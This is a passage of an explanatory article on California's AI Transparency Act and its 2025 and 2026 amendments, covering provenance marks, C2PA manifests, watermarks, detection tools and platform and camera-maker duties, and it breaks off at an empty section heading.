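# California's AI Transparency Act: SB 942, AB 853, SB 1000 and why the law was rewritten twice

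## What the Act regulates and when each part begins

The California AI Transparency Act is a state law on identifying the origin of digital images, video and audio. It requires companies that make generative AI systems to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the files those systems produce, and to offer the public a free tool for checking the marks. Other parts apply to large social media platforms, websites that host AI models for download, and the makers of cameras and phones. The Act is in California's Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757, and carries a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation.

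The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942, a Senate bill by Josh Becker. In 2025, AB 853, an Assembly bill by Buffy Wicks, expanded the Act and postponed its start. In 2026, SB 1000, also by Becker, rewrote the Act's central duties.

Under the Act, a *GenAI system* is an AI that can generate synthetic text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. A *covered provider* is a person or company that creates such a system and makes it publicly accessible in California. Until SB 1000, the term covered only providers whose systems had more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. The marking duties apply to images, video and audio but not to text, so a chatbot's essay needs no mark. Text was left out because nobody could yet embed disclosures in it at scale, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 942, *California AI Transparency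 Act* (2024). *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, notes that paraphrasing can still defeat every text watermark and that short passages are hard to check at all.

### The problem lawmakers named

People have long treated recordings as good evidence that something happened. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) explains that fakes used to be relatively easy to detect, but generative AI made convincing ones cheap to produce. The Assembly committee's 2024 analysis lists several cases. A multinational company's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after a video conference in which everyone except the victim was a fake. Students at a California middle school circulated fabricated nude images of sixteen eighth-graders. Between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents got calls in an imitation of President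 Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. The committee also wrote that fake audio "influenced" Slovakia's 2023 election. The recordings spread days before the vote and the candidate they targeted lost, but nobody showed that they caused the loss. Labels are better suited to clips that strangers share online and mistake for real. They help less on a live video call, where an employee has no file to check, or when classmates pass around a faked nude that they may well know is fake.

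### How a file can carry its history

The oldest method is *metadata*, information stored in a file about its content. A photograph's metadata might include the camera model, the time and the precise location, often in the Exif format. Metadata is useful but easy to forge, since anyone can rewrite it with common software.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard that makes such rewriting detectable. Software that follows the standard writes a *manifest*, which states what made the file, when, with what edits, and whether AI played a part. The manifest also includes a cryptographic hash, a string of digits computed from the content that changes if even one pixel does. The software then signs the whole manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has since altered the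 picture or the manifest.

That makes the record tamper-evident, but C2PA confirms that someone can still remove the metadata. A valid signature establishes who signed the record and that it is intact, but not whether the picture shows what its caption claims. A viewer who has never heard of the signer learns little from the signature.

An *invisible watermark* is a pattern that an encoder adds by changing the pixels or sound too slightly for a person to notice, and that a matching decoder can find later. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive operations that remove the metadata. A small or low-resolution image may not have room for a full record, but the watermark can carry just an identifier or a link that leads to one. If a file loses its signed manifest, the identifier in the watermark can then be used to find a stored copy. Young and colleagues recommend using watermarks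 and signed manifests together where possible.

The public checking tools covered by the Act could make watermarks easier to remove. Reading a watermark requires the right decoder, and the company that owns the decoder has a reason to guard it, because an attacker with unlimited access can alter a file a little, test it, and repeat until the decoder no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues therefore advise extra safeguards, such as several watermarks in one file, before a company opens its detector to the public.

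The Act classifies marks by whether a person can perceive them, not by technology. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines "manifest" as "easily perceived, understood, or recognized by a natural person" and "latent" as present but not manifest. A caption reading "Made with AI" in the corner of an image is a *manifest disclosure*, as is a spoken notice at the start of an audio clip. (This "manifest" is unrelated to a C2PA manifest, which is normally hidden.) Signed metadata and invisible watermarks can both serve as a *latent disclosure*. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out in 2024 that SB 942 carefully avoided the word "watermark" so that providers could choose their method.

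SB 1000 removed both definitions and the duty to offer manifest disclosures, though the term "latent disclosure" is still in the Act. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a latent disclosure to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It does not require the user's name. The Act uses *system provenance data* to mean information about the device, system or service that produced a file, or about the file's authenticity, that nobody could reasonably tie to a particular user.

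### One image, from the generator to the feed

The Act puts its main duty on the company behind an AI generator, when the generator creates an image. If someone generates a convincing photograph of a flooded street in Sacramento, that company is best placed to mark it, because its software can write a signed manifest into the file and embed a watermark in the pixels as it makes the picture.

If the user crops the picture, an editing program that supports C2PA can add a new signed manifest that records the crop and lists the original picture as an "ingredient". A program without that support may leave the old manifest unchanged, so its hash no longer matches the cropped pixels. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata. The watermark may survive because the screenshot copies the pixels, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in 2024 that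 common screenshot, compression and editing tools can strip watermarks too. The committee also described the reverse, in which someone feeds a genuine photograph into a generator and gets back the same photograph with an AI mark on it.

Next the user posts the flooded-street file on a social network, whose software can read the metadata, keep it or discard it. The Act's rules for a *large online platform* will apply at this step. The term covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines that distribute other people's content and have more than 2,000,000 unique monthly users. From 2027 these platforms must look for provenance data in widely adopted formats and show users what they find, and they must not knowingly remove it.

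Finally, a stranger sees the flooded street in a feed. At a glance, she can learn only what the platform displays. If it displays nothing, she can upload the picture to a provider's free checker or paste in a link. SB 942 called this checker an *AI detection tool*. SB 1000 renamed it a *disclosure verification tool*, which describes it better because the tool can read marks instead of guessing from how the picture looks. Each provider's checker only has to recognise the output of that provider's own systems, so a viewer who doesn't know which generator made the picture may have to try several. A shared format shortens the search, since any program that supports C2PA can read a C2PA manifest, whichever company wrote it.

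### The three-step plan

Legislative staff had a scheme for covering this whole route. The Assembly committee's 2024 analysis, repeating a point from the same committee's work on another bill, described content authentication as a problem that lawmakers could "theoretically" solve in three easy steps:

1. Require a "fake" label on all content that GenAI systems produce.
2. Require a "real" label on all content that cameras and other recording devices produce.
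3. Require all social media platforms to display these labels prominently.

The other bill, AB 3211, also by Wicks, would have covered the labelling of AI content, recording devices and platforms all at once. SB 942 covered only the labelling, and AB 853 added the other two a year later.

Each step makes up for a weakness in the others. If only AI content carries marks, a viewer can infer almost nothing from a missing mark, because the picture may be a genuine photograph, may come from a generator that adds no mark, or may have had its mark removed. Marks on genuine recordings give honest photographers evidence that their work is real. Hidden marks of either kind are of little use to people who never see them, which is why the Act also places a duty on platforms.

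By June 2026 the plan had become more modest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000, still has the three steps, but the aim is now to label "a significant portion" of genuine content. That is closer to what the legislature enacted. AB 853 covers only devices that manufacturers first produce for sale in California from 2028 on. Existing phones and cameras can go on making unmarked recordings, so many files will have no mark for years. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust these files is "Maybe."

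The words "fake" and "real" are also staff shorthand, and they overstate what the marks show, since an AI-generated diagram can be accurate and an unedited photograph can show a staged scene. Becker used a better comparison around the time the law took effect, describing the embedded information as a "nutrition list" of what went into making the content, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*.

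### Operative dates and the urgency clause

Most new California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A statute can also set a later *operative date*, when a particular duty becomes binding. The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), the entry for SB 942 in the state's official code, gives an effective date of 1 January 2025 and an operative date of 1 January 2026. The Act was therefore law throughout 2025, but companies had no duties under it that year.

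AB 853 moved the operative date to 2 August 2026, to match the European Union's AI Act. As an ordinary statute, AB 853 took effect on 1 January 2026, the very day on which the provider duties would otherwise have begun. (A press release, Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), puts the eventual start a day too early.)

An *urgency statute* takes effect as soon as it becomes law, but it needs two-thirds of each house, which in the 40-member Senate means 27 votes, and the legislature must state why the matter cannot wait. For SB 1000, the stated reason was the need to combat misinformation, fraud and extortion. In June 2026 the Assembly committee still expected the bill to correct the Act before the provider duties began on 2 August, but Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign it until 30 September. Providers were therefore under the old text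 for a little over eight weeks, and the new text then applied immediately. Without the urgency clause, the old text would have stayed in force until 1 January 2027. SB 1000 also ends any lawsuit from those eight weeks over conduct that the new text allows.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 2713 by Wicks, on the same day. It revises the duties of large online platforms. It could pass as an ordinary majority-vote bill because those duties do not begin until 1 January 2027.

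Readers need three more terms to follow the timetable. A *GenAI hosting platform* is a website or application that offers the source code or model weights of a GenAI system for download. A *capture device* is anything that records photographs, audio or video, from a studio camera to a phone. *Assistive technology* is equipment that helps people with disabilities, such as a synthetic voice for someone who can no longer speak because of illness.

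| Date | Event | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2024 | Governor signs the original Act | SB 942 |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor signs the extension and the delay | AB 853 |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties of covered providers begin | SB 942, on the date set by AB 853 |
| 30 September 2026 | Governor signs the rewrite, with immediate effect, and the companion bill on platforms | SB 1000, AB 2713 |
| 1 January 2027 | Duties of large online platforms and GenAI hosting platforms begin | AB 853; AB 2713 for large online platforms |
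| 1 January 2028 | Duties of capture device manufacturers begin, for devices first produced for sale in California from that day | AB 853 |
| 1 January 2029 | Exemption for assistive GenAI systems ends, and latent disclosures must state whether a system is primarily assistive | SB 1000 |

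## SB 942 (2024): the company that makes the AI system should label its output

SB 942 was the first step of the three-step plan. Senator Josh Becker, who represents Silicon Valley, argued that companies that make AI generators should label what their systems produce and help the public check files that have no visible label. These companies control a file when it is created, and everyone who handles it later depends on what the company put in it.

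### The case for starting with the maker

The company that made an AI image generator can check a picture for its own mark, while an outsider has to look for statistical traces with software that makes many mistakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on this difference in June 2024 when it answered Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported the marks but opposed a compulsory detection tool. The group had pointed out that one popular detector rated parts of the United States Constitution as very likely AI-generated. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, it also said it expected such tools to flag the writing of non-native English speakers too often. Both complaints are about programs that judge a text by its style. They had some force in April, when SB 942 still required each company's tool to recognise text. By June the Assembly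 committee was removing that requirement, and a company would only have to recognise images, video and audio from its own systems.

The Assembly staff also suggested a method that needs no mark. A company whose generator runs entirely online could keep a record of everything it produces, perhaps as cryptographic hashes, and compare uploaded files with that record. Such hashes would find only exact copies, though.

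Large AI companies had already promised much of what Becker wanted. At the White House in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to develop provenance data or watermarks for AI-generated audio and visual content, and to build tools that determine whether a particular file came from their systems. The mark would identify the service but did not have to identify the user. The Senate committee reproduced these commitments in its analysis. SB 942 has the same basic design, but as a law it would also bind companies that had promised nothing. The voluntary commitments excluded content that people can easily tell from reality or recognise as a company's AI output, such as an assistant's default voice. SB 942 had no such exception, so it required a hidden mark even on an obvious cartoon.

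Replying to industry critics in April, Senator Josh Becker accepted that watermarking "will not prevent all forms of abuse" but expected it to give some protection. That is a reasonable case for marking by default, because many people who post AI images have no reason to remove a hidden mark. The case is weaker for the harms Becker mentioned most often, deepfake pornography and fabricated political messages, because the people behind them have the most to gain from removing the mark. In a press release, *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, Becker also described knowing whether something is AI-generated as a consumer's right, which would make a label useful even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

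### The visible label and the hidden mark

The enacted bill gave covered providers two duties about marks. The first was to offer users a manifest disclosure, the visible or audible kind, for any image, video or audio that the system created or altered. The label had to identify the content as AI-generated, and it had to be clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person. The user could decline it. (A later section covers the dispute over whether people should have to see a label.)

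The second duty was to include a latent disclosure, whatever the user wanted. It had to convey four items:

1. the provider's name
2. the GenAI system that made or changed the file, by name and version number
3. the date and time when it did so
4. a unique identifier

For the flooded Sacramento street, the mark might therefore list the company's name, version 3.1 of its image generator, 9:12 a.m. on 4 August 2026 and a long serial number. The mark could contain this information or link to a "permanent internet website" that showed it. Assembly staff pointed out that a provider could repeat a short link many times across a picture, so a cropped version would probably still contain a readable copy of the link.

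The latent disclosure also had to be detectable by the provider's own detection tool, "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", and either permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

The bill did not name an industry standard or let any agency choose one. C2PA was the obvious candidate. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.ai, told the Assembly committee that OpenAI already used it for its DALL-E image generator, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). But C2PA metadata can be removed, so on its own it fits the bill's condition about industry standards much better than the one about permanence. A cautious provider would therefore have added an invisible watermark.

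The visible label and the hidden mark had to be hard to remove only as far as this was "technically feasible", and the hidden mark had to convey the four items only as far as this was "technically feasible and reasonable". These limits did not apply to the basic duty to include a hidden mark, or to the requirements that the provider's tool could find it and that it follow industry standards. A company could therefore argue that a tiny image had no room for a version number, but not that marking images was too difficult in general.

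The wording also left a gap for edited photographs. The visible label and the detection tool covered content that the system "created or altered", but the duty to include a hidden mark mentioned only AI-generated content "created by" the system. If someone uploaded a real photograph of a dry street and had the generator add a flood, the provider could have argued that the result needed no hidden mark. However, the hidden mark had to identify the system that "created or altered" the content, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover edits too.

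### The detection tool

The detection tool had to be free and to meet six criteria:

1. It let a user assess whether the provider's GenAI system had created or altered an image, video or audio file.
2. It showed any system provenance data that it found in the file.
3. It did not show any *personal provenance data*, meaning provenance data that contains personal information or that someone could reasonably tie to a particular user.
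4. It was open to the public, though the provider could limit access reasonably where there were "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of its system.
5. It accepted an uploaded file or a link to content online.
6. It had an application programming interface (API), through which other software could use the tool without going to the provider's website.

The sixth criterion made the scheme more practical. If every provider had an API, someone else could build a single website or browser extension that sent a picture to all of the tools at once. The bill did not require anyone to build one, but Tom Kemp, a technology policy author who helped draft it, predicted "an ecosystem of tools" of this kind in Senator Josh Becker's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*.

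The bill also protected the people who had made the content. A viewer could use the tool to learn which system had produced a picture but not who had typed the prompt, and the provider could not retain any personal provenance data from files that people submitted. But the bill did not specify what the unique identifier should identify. If a company could use it to look up an account, the identifier might itself count as personal provenance data, which the tool could not display.

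The second group was the tool's users. A provider could not collect or keep their personal information, except for the contact details of users who sent feedback and agreed to be contacted. It could use those details only to evaluate and improve the tool. It also had to delete submitted files once it no longer needed them to comply with the law.

The bill set no minimum accuracy for the tool. Providers had to collect feedback on how well it worked and use the relevant parts in "any attempt" to improve it, but the bill did not require them to try to improve it.

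### What a violation cost

A covered provider that broke the law owed $5,000 per violation, and each day of noncompliance counted as a separate violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue for the money, and a plaintiff who won could also recover reasonable legal fees and costs.

A company that ran an image generator for 30 days without putting hidden marks in the pictures would owe $150,000, if each day counted as one $5,000 violation. For a full year, the penalty would be $1,825,000.

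The bill did not settle whether violations should be counted that way. Suppose the same company also had no detection tool during those 30 days. If each neglected duty was a separate violation each day, there were 60 violations and the penalty was $300,000. If each unmarked picture was a violation, and the generator made 10,000 pictures a day, there were 300,000 violations and the penalty was $1.5 billion. The daily rule suggests the smaller figures, because it would add almost nothing if every file already counted as a violation. But the bill did not make the day the only unit, so a city attorney could have argued for the larger count.

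### How the bill changed between January and August

SB 942 started as a single sentence stating the legislature's intention to let consumers "easily determine" whether images, audio, video or text came from generative AI. The first full version, in March, was much stricter than the law Governor Newsom signed.

| Version (2024) | Visible label | Hidden mark | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | None | None | Statement of intent only |
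| 20 March | Required, including on text | Required, but not on text | Adds the detection tool, a state registry and the $5,000 penalty |
| 16 May | Required, including on text | Required, but not on text | Removes the registry |
| 20 June | User's choice | Required, with five items | Removes the word "text" from the duties |
| 3 July | User's choice | Required, with five items | Lets city attorneys and county counsels seek the penalty |
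| 19 August | User's choice | Required, with four items where "technically feasible" | Sets the start at 1 January 2026 |
| 23 August, as enacted | User's choice | Required, with four items where "technically feasible and reasonable" | Lets providers limit access to the tool for security reasons; exempts some media products |

The March draft would have required providers to register with the California Department of Technology, which could charge them a fee. The department would have published a list of providers with links to their detection tools, giving users one official page where they could find every provider's tool. On 16 May, the Senate Appropriations Committee's amendments removed the registry, the fee and the special fund that would have held the fees, probably because of cost. The committee considers what bills would cost the state, and the bill's action history shows that ten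 days earlier it had placed SB 942 on its suspense file, where it holds more expensive bills. Oakland Privacy had opposed the registry because it thought the state should not appear to endorse unreliable tools.

Legislators removed text from the bill in two stages. The main opponents were the industry groups TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice. In TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), they told legislators that nobody could comply because no program could watermark text. They had partly misread the bill, since its hidden mark never applied to text. But the March draft required the detection tool to recognise text, and it is hard to see how a company could do that reliably for a short, unmarked paragraph. By 11 June, in a letter to two committee chairs, TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), the same groups were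 saying only that text watermarking was "in its infancy".

The Assembly privacy committee agreed that marking text was not yet feasible at scale, and its June amendments removed the word "text" from the duties. They kept the phrase "other digital content", which the committee's staff warned could still cover text. The 19 August draft replaced that phrase with a closed list of images, video, audio and combinations of these.

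The committee's June amendments also made the visible label optional. Its staff considered the hidden mark "more important by far", which may explain the change. In their June letter, the industry groups had instead favoured telling consumers about AI content in the short term and leaving watermarks until the technology was more mature. The final law made the hidden marks compulsory and let users decide whether to add a visible label.

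Until 19 August, the bill required the hidden mark to identify which parts of the content the AI had created or altered, and it required the detection tool to let users see this information. Under that version, a viewer of the Sacramento picture could have learned whether AI had added the floodwater or only brightened the sky. Under the enacted version, she could learn only that a particular system had worked on the picture at a particular time.

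### Why the industry groups stopped opposing it

In their June letter, the four groups supported the goal of building trust through provenance data and watermarks. Their main complaints were that California was acting too soon and should leave the matter to the federal government. President Biden had ordered the Department of Commerce to identify standards and techniques for labelling and authenticating content, and the groups wanted the state to wait for the result. At the 18 June hearing, Senator Scott Wiener answered a similar argument against another AI bill by saying that nothing coming from the federal government at that time was enforceable. His point applies equally to SB 942, because a federal report on techniques could help companies choose a watermark but could not make them use one.

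Their technical objection was stronger. The letter reported that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken all the watermarking methods then available and had also inserted false marks into images. Becker's answer, that partial protection was better than none, addresses the broken marks but not the false ones, which can do new harm by making a genuine photograph look AI-generated. The enacted bill required marks to be hard to remove but not hard to forge. Its condition about industry standards may have indirectly made forgery harder, because C2PA manifests carry a signature that others cannot easily copy.

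The groups also criticised the bill's "standards for large online platforms", although no draft of SB 942 had any. They argued that a company could not reliably detect content from another company's AI, but the detection tool only ever covered the provider's own output.

At the 18 June hearing, TechNet's Dylan Hoffman was still formally opposed, but he said he liked the amended bill's general approach because it was less prescriptive. Assembly staff similarly described SB 942 as a "floor" on which companies could innovate, in contrast to Buffy Wicks's AB 3211, which specifically required watermarks.

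The August amendments led the four groups to move to neutral. They announced this in a second letter, TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), on 24 August, the day after the last amendments. They still expected compliance to take significant investment and some innovation, but said the amendments and the later start date had eased their concerns about technical feasibility and the "integrity of the covered AI systems". The quoted phrase closely matches the 23 August clause that let providers limit access to the detection tool. This concern was fair, since an open tool can help attackers remove watermarks. The same round of amendments also dropped the requirement that a provider "create" the tool, so it could offer one built by somebody else.

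The bill passed both houses easily. The Senate approved it 32 to 1 on 21 May, and the Assembly approved it 73 to 0 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 35 to 2 the next day. No organisation had registered support by the first committee hearing in April, but by the signing in September Becker's office listed four supporters: Oakland Privacy, Transparency Coalition.ai, the children's advocacy group PERK, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of Common Cause. The office listed no opposition, which was accurate if only organised groups are counted.

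### What the bill left to the viewer

The most persistent critic was Alan Kyle, a technology policy specialist. He had earlier attacked the compulsory labels and the inclusion of text, but he accepted that the June amendments fixed both. In Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*, he argued that the detection tools still made the bill fundamentally flawed. A user would have to upload a suspicious video to one company's tool after another until something matched, each with its own error rate. He asked how many websites that would take: "Is it 5? 15? Maybe 50?" He also complained that small companies would have only four months to build a tool, which the legislature fixed by moving the start date to 2026.

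Kyle's main objection is harder to answer. He quoted an example from an analysis prepared for the Assembly Judiciary Committee, in which someone sees a video of President Biden telling people not to vote, uploads it to a provider's tool and learns that it is AI-generated. For this to work, the viewer has to suspect the video, know that such tools exist and find the right one. The people a fake fools completely are the least likely to check it. Kemp's ecosystem of tools could save viewers from visiting fifty websites, but they would still have to think of checking.

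The tools were also of little use to someone who wanted to defend a real recording. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had warned about the "liar's dividend", in which public awareness of deepfakes helps a dishonest person dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. If a politician did this, a journalist could run the recording through every provider's tool and get no match, but the politician could reply that the mark had been removed or that the recording came from a small generator that the law didn't cover. SB 942 had no rule for cameras or voice recorders that would have let the journalist show where the recording came from.

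Under the bill, only the provider had to read the marks, and no one had to display them. Social networks, search engines and messaging services had no duties. A network could receive the flooded-street picture containing a complete signed record, delete the record during upload and show the picture to millions of people without a label.

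## AB 853 (2025): platforms should show the labels and cameras should mark real recordings

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote AB 853 to close two gaps she saw in SB 942. Most phones and cameras gave people no way to mark a recording as genuine, and social networks could lose or hide the marks on AI content before anyone saw them. The bill's sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). In California, a sponsor is the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. Wicks and CITED had tried to pass a much larger bill the year before, and AB 853 is best understood as what they saved from it.

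### AB 3211, the 2024 bill that covered everyone

AB 3211 would have regulated AI companies, platforms and camera makers in one law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) summarises an early draft from June 2024, which would have required AI companies to use "imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermarks. A company that broke the law could have owed $1 million or 5% of its annual global revenue, whichever was greater.

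Wicks softened the bill over the summer, most of all on 22 August, nine days before the session ended. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), still went well beyond SB 942:

- AI companies of any size whose systems could produce realistic fakes had to mark their output. They also had to test whether outsiders could remove the marks or add false ones.
- Platforms with at least 2,000,000 monthly users in California had to label synthetic content that carried readable provenance data. They had to label files without such data as having "unknown provenance".
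- New recording devices had to let users mark genuine recordings, and manufacturers had to offer software updates for older devices where this was feasible and secure.
- Nobody could offer a tool designed mainly to remove provenance data in a way likely to deceive consumers.

The testing rule covered forged marks, which SB 942 did not address. The "unknown provenance" label was a weaker idea because in 2026 it would have appeared on nearly every picture online, and people would probably have learned to ignore it.

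The bill drew support from an unusual mix of groups, including the union SEIU California, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, OpenAI, Adobe and two companies that sell watermarking technology, Digimarc and Steg.AI. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*, reported that Microsoft had also written in support, but the Senate's list of supporters doesn't include it. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft all belong to C2PA (PetaPixel, *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images*, 2024), so they already had a standard they could use to comply with the bill.

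Oakland Privacy opposed the bill, as did the four industry groups that had just stopped opposing SB 942, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The industry groups argued that a platform could mark what its own AI tools produced but could not reliably detect the output of another company's tools. (The same complaint appears in their letter on SB 942, where it doesn't make sense, so they had probably reused the paragraph.) The objection was sound for watermarks that only their owner can decode, but much weaker for C2PA manifests, which any platform can read.

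The Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62 to 0 in May, and three Senate committees approved it. But on 31 August Senator Gonzalez had it moved to the inactive file, and the legislature adjourned that day without considering it, as Bloomberg Law's *Comprehensive AI Watermarking Legislation Passed in California* (2024) reported. The bill's history gives no reason. Cost may have counted against it, since the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the Department of Technology to need "tens of millions of dollars annually" to run the scheme, though the department's own itemised figures were about $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that. AB 3211 was also overshadowed by SB 1047, a bill on safety testing for AI models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024).

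A narrower bill, AB 1791, would have stopped social networks from removing system provenance data. It also died in the Senate, according to Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024). So SB 942 reached the governor without a companion bill covering platforms or cameras.

### What AB 853 revived

AB 853 left the rules for AI companies to SB 942 and adopted milder versions of the other two parts of AB 3211, which covered platforms and cameras. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) includes the enacted text, the drafts and the committee analyses.

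| Subject | AB 3211, final draft | AB 853, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Marking, testing and a public detection tool | Left to SB 942 |
| Marked files on platforms | Label on synthetic content | Information on AI content and on camera recordings |
| Unmarked files on platforms | "Unknown provenance" label | No duty |
| New cameras and phones | Mark is optional | Mark is on by default, where feasible |
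| Older cameras and phones | Software update, where feasible and secure | No duty |
| Tools that remove marks | Banned if likely to deceive | No rule |
| Penalty | Up to $100,000 per violation, set by a state department | $5,000 per violation, won in court |

AB 853 also added a duty for websites that offer AI models for download. The bill gave no state department a supervising role, which made it cheaper. The California Department of Justice estimated its costs at about $1 million or less, for two lawyers, an analyst and a legal secretary, and warned that it could not do the work without new money.

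CITED argued that the law also had to apply when somebody makes a recording and when a platform spreads it. The platform argument is stronger. Most people see pictures on services like Instagram and X, so the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to move the work of checking from viewers to the services. This would help people who don't suspect that a picture is AI-generated, whom SB 942 had left out. The committee's staff also had some evidence that this was practical. In April 2025 Meta was already reading C2PA data to label AI content on its services, but it didn't let users see the data.

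The staff's best point about cameras was that only a limited number of companies make them. Few people can build a phone, while anyone can alter an open-source image generator so that it leaves no mark. The staff also claimed, without giving figures, that recording devices produce far less content than AI systems do. It is hard to see why the amount matters when each device marks its own files.

Labels may change fewer minds than CITED hoped. In July 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a Politico article on the fake videos that circulated during that summer's protests in Los Angeles. According to the article, research shows that misinformation rarely changes people's minds and mostly reinforces what they already believe. If so, a label that contradicts a viewer's beliefs may not change many minds either. Labels would still help viewers without strong opinions and journalists who want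 to check a clip before using it.

### What platforms must do from 2027

AB 853 gave large online platforms four duties from 1 January 2027. (AB 2713 revised them in September 2026, before they began.) A platform must:

1. detect whether a file carries provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body"
2. tell users when system provenance data "reliably indicates" that a GenAI system made or substantially altered the file, or that a capture device recorded it
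3. let users inspect all the system provenance data that follows such a standard
4. not knowingly remove that data, or a digital signature that follows such a standard, as far as this is technically feasible

The platform must give users a clear and conspicuous notice of whether provenance data is available, which AI system or device made the file, and whether the file has any digital signatures. The platform can choose whether to show the full record on the page, offer a copy of the file with the data attached, or link to another website or app that displays the record.

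A platform therefore only has to read marks in a standard format, and doesn't have to judge whether a picture looks artificial. The bill doesn't name the standard, and C2PA isn't the only candidate. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, told legislators that it had published its own, called ANSI/CTA-2125.

This wording did not match SB 942, which required AI companies to use marks "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". A company could have argued that a private watermark met that requirement because watermarking is common in the industry. But no standards body would have adopted that particular watermark, so no platform would have had to look for it.

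The bill also doesn't define when data "reliably indicates" something. An unsigned note in a file's metadata presumably doesn't meet that standard. A valid signature from an unknown company is a harder case, and platforms would need some way to decide which signers to trust.

AB 3211 counted only a platform's users in California, but AB 853's threshold of 2,000,000 users is not limited to the state. A messaging service qualifies as a platform only if a user can send something to more than 100 people at once. The law exempts broadband and telephone companies.

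### A real photograph and an AI video

Suppose that in March 2028 a journalist uses a newly released camera to photograph a real flood on a Sacramento street. The camera writes a signed record of its maker, model and version, and the time, 7:40 a.m. on 3 March. The journalist posts the picture on a large social network.

The network makes a smaller copy for phone screens and, if its software supports C2PA, adds a new manifest that records the resizing. Readers can see that a camera of that model took the picture, and they can open the record to find the date. If a city official dismisses the flood photo as AI-generated, the journalist has evidence that SB 942 did not provide.

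The date in a camera record is useful even when no AI is involved. The Politico article mentions that during the George Floyd protests of 2020, people passed off old videos of explosions in other countries as new. A signed date would show that such videos were old. But a camera record can also mislead. If someone displays an AI-generated flood on a good screen and photographs it, the photo will have a genuine camera record.

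One of the Los Angeles fakes showed a protester preaching peace and then throwing a Molotov cocktail. Suppose someone makes a similar AI video in 2027 with a generator that attaches a C2PA manifest, and posts the original file. The platform has to detect the manifest, tell viewers which AI system made the video, and let them inspect the record. Viewers can then learn in the feed that the video is AI-generated, without already suspecting it or visiting another website.

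If a second user records the clip from a screen and posts the recording, the new file has no manifest. An invisible watermark may have survived, but the platform has to look for it only if the watermark follows an adopted standard. If the platform finds nothing, it can legally show the video without any notice, because the user lost the record before the upload. AB 3211 would have required an "unknown provenance" label on this copy, but also on millions of genuine home videos.

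### What camera makers must do from 2028

The rule for capture devices applies to any device its manufacturer "first produced for sale in the state" on or after 1 January 2028. The device must give users the option to include a latent disclosure and must embed latent disclosures by default. Together, these requirements mean that marking is initially on and the buyer can turn it off, which is also how TechNet and CCIA read the bill.

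The hidden mark must convey the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. It doesn't have to include a location, the user's name or a unique identifier. In April, the Assembly privacy committee suggested requiring an identifier for each file, to match SB 942, but no draft included one.

The word "first" probably limits the rule to new models. If so, a company that launched a phone in 2027 could keep making it in 2028 without the mark. Manufacturers also have to comply only to the extent that this is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications. If no standards body has produced a workable format for cheap voice recorders by 2028, their makers may not have to do anything.

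These limits reflect how few devices could do this in 2025. Nikon and Leica had developed cameras that embed provenance data, but the Assembly committee knew of no video camera that did, and no phone that could do it for ordinary photographs. Samsung had announced a phone with a tool for reading such data. Committee staff took the Nikon and Leica cameras as proof that manufacturers could build the feature, and noted that free, open-source code for it already existed for images, video and audio. This is reasonable evidence that expensive still cameras could include the feature, but weaker evidence that a $40 voice recorder could.

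A larger weakness is that AB 853 doesn't require the camera's mark to be signed, secure or hard to remove. Many cameras already write their make, model and the time into Exif metadata, a widely adopted format, so a manufacturer could argue that it complies without changing anything. That would defeat the purpose, since anyone can edit Exif data and a platform could reasonably decline to treat it as reliable.

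### What changed between February and September

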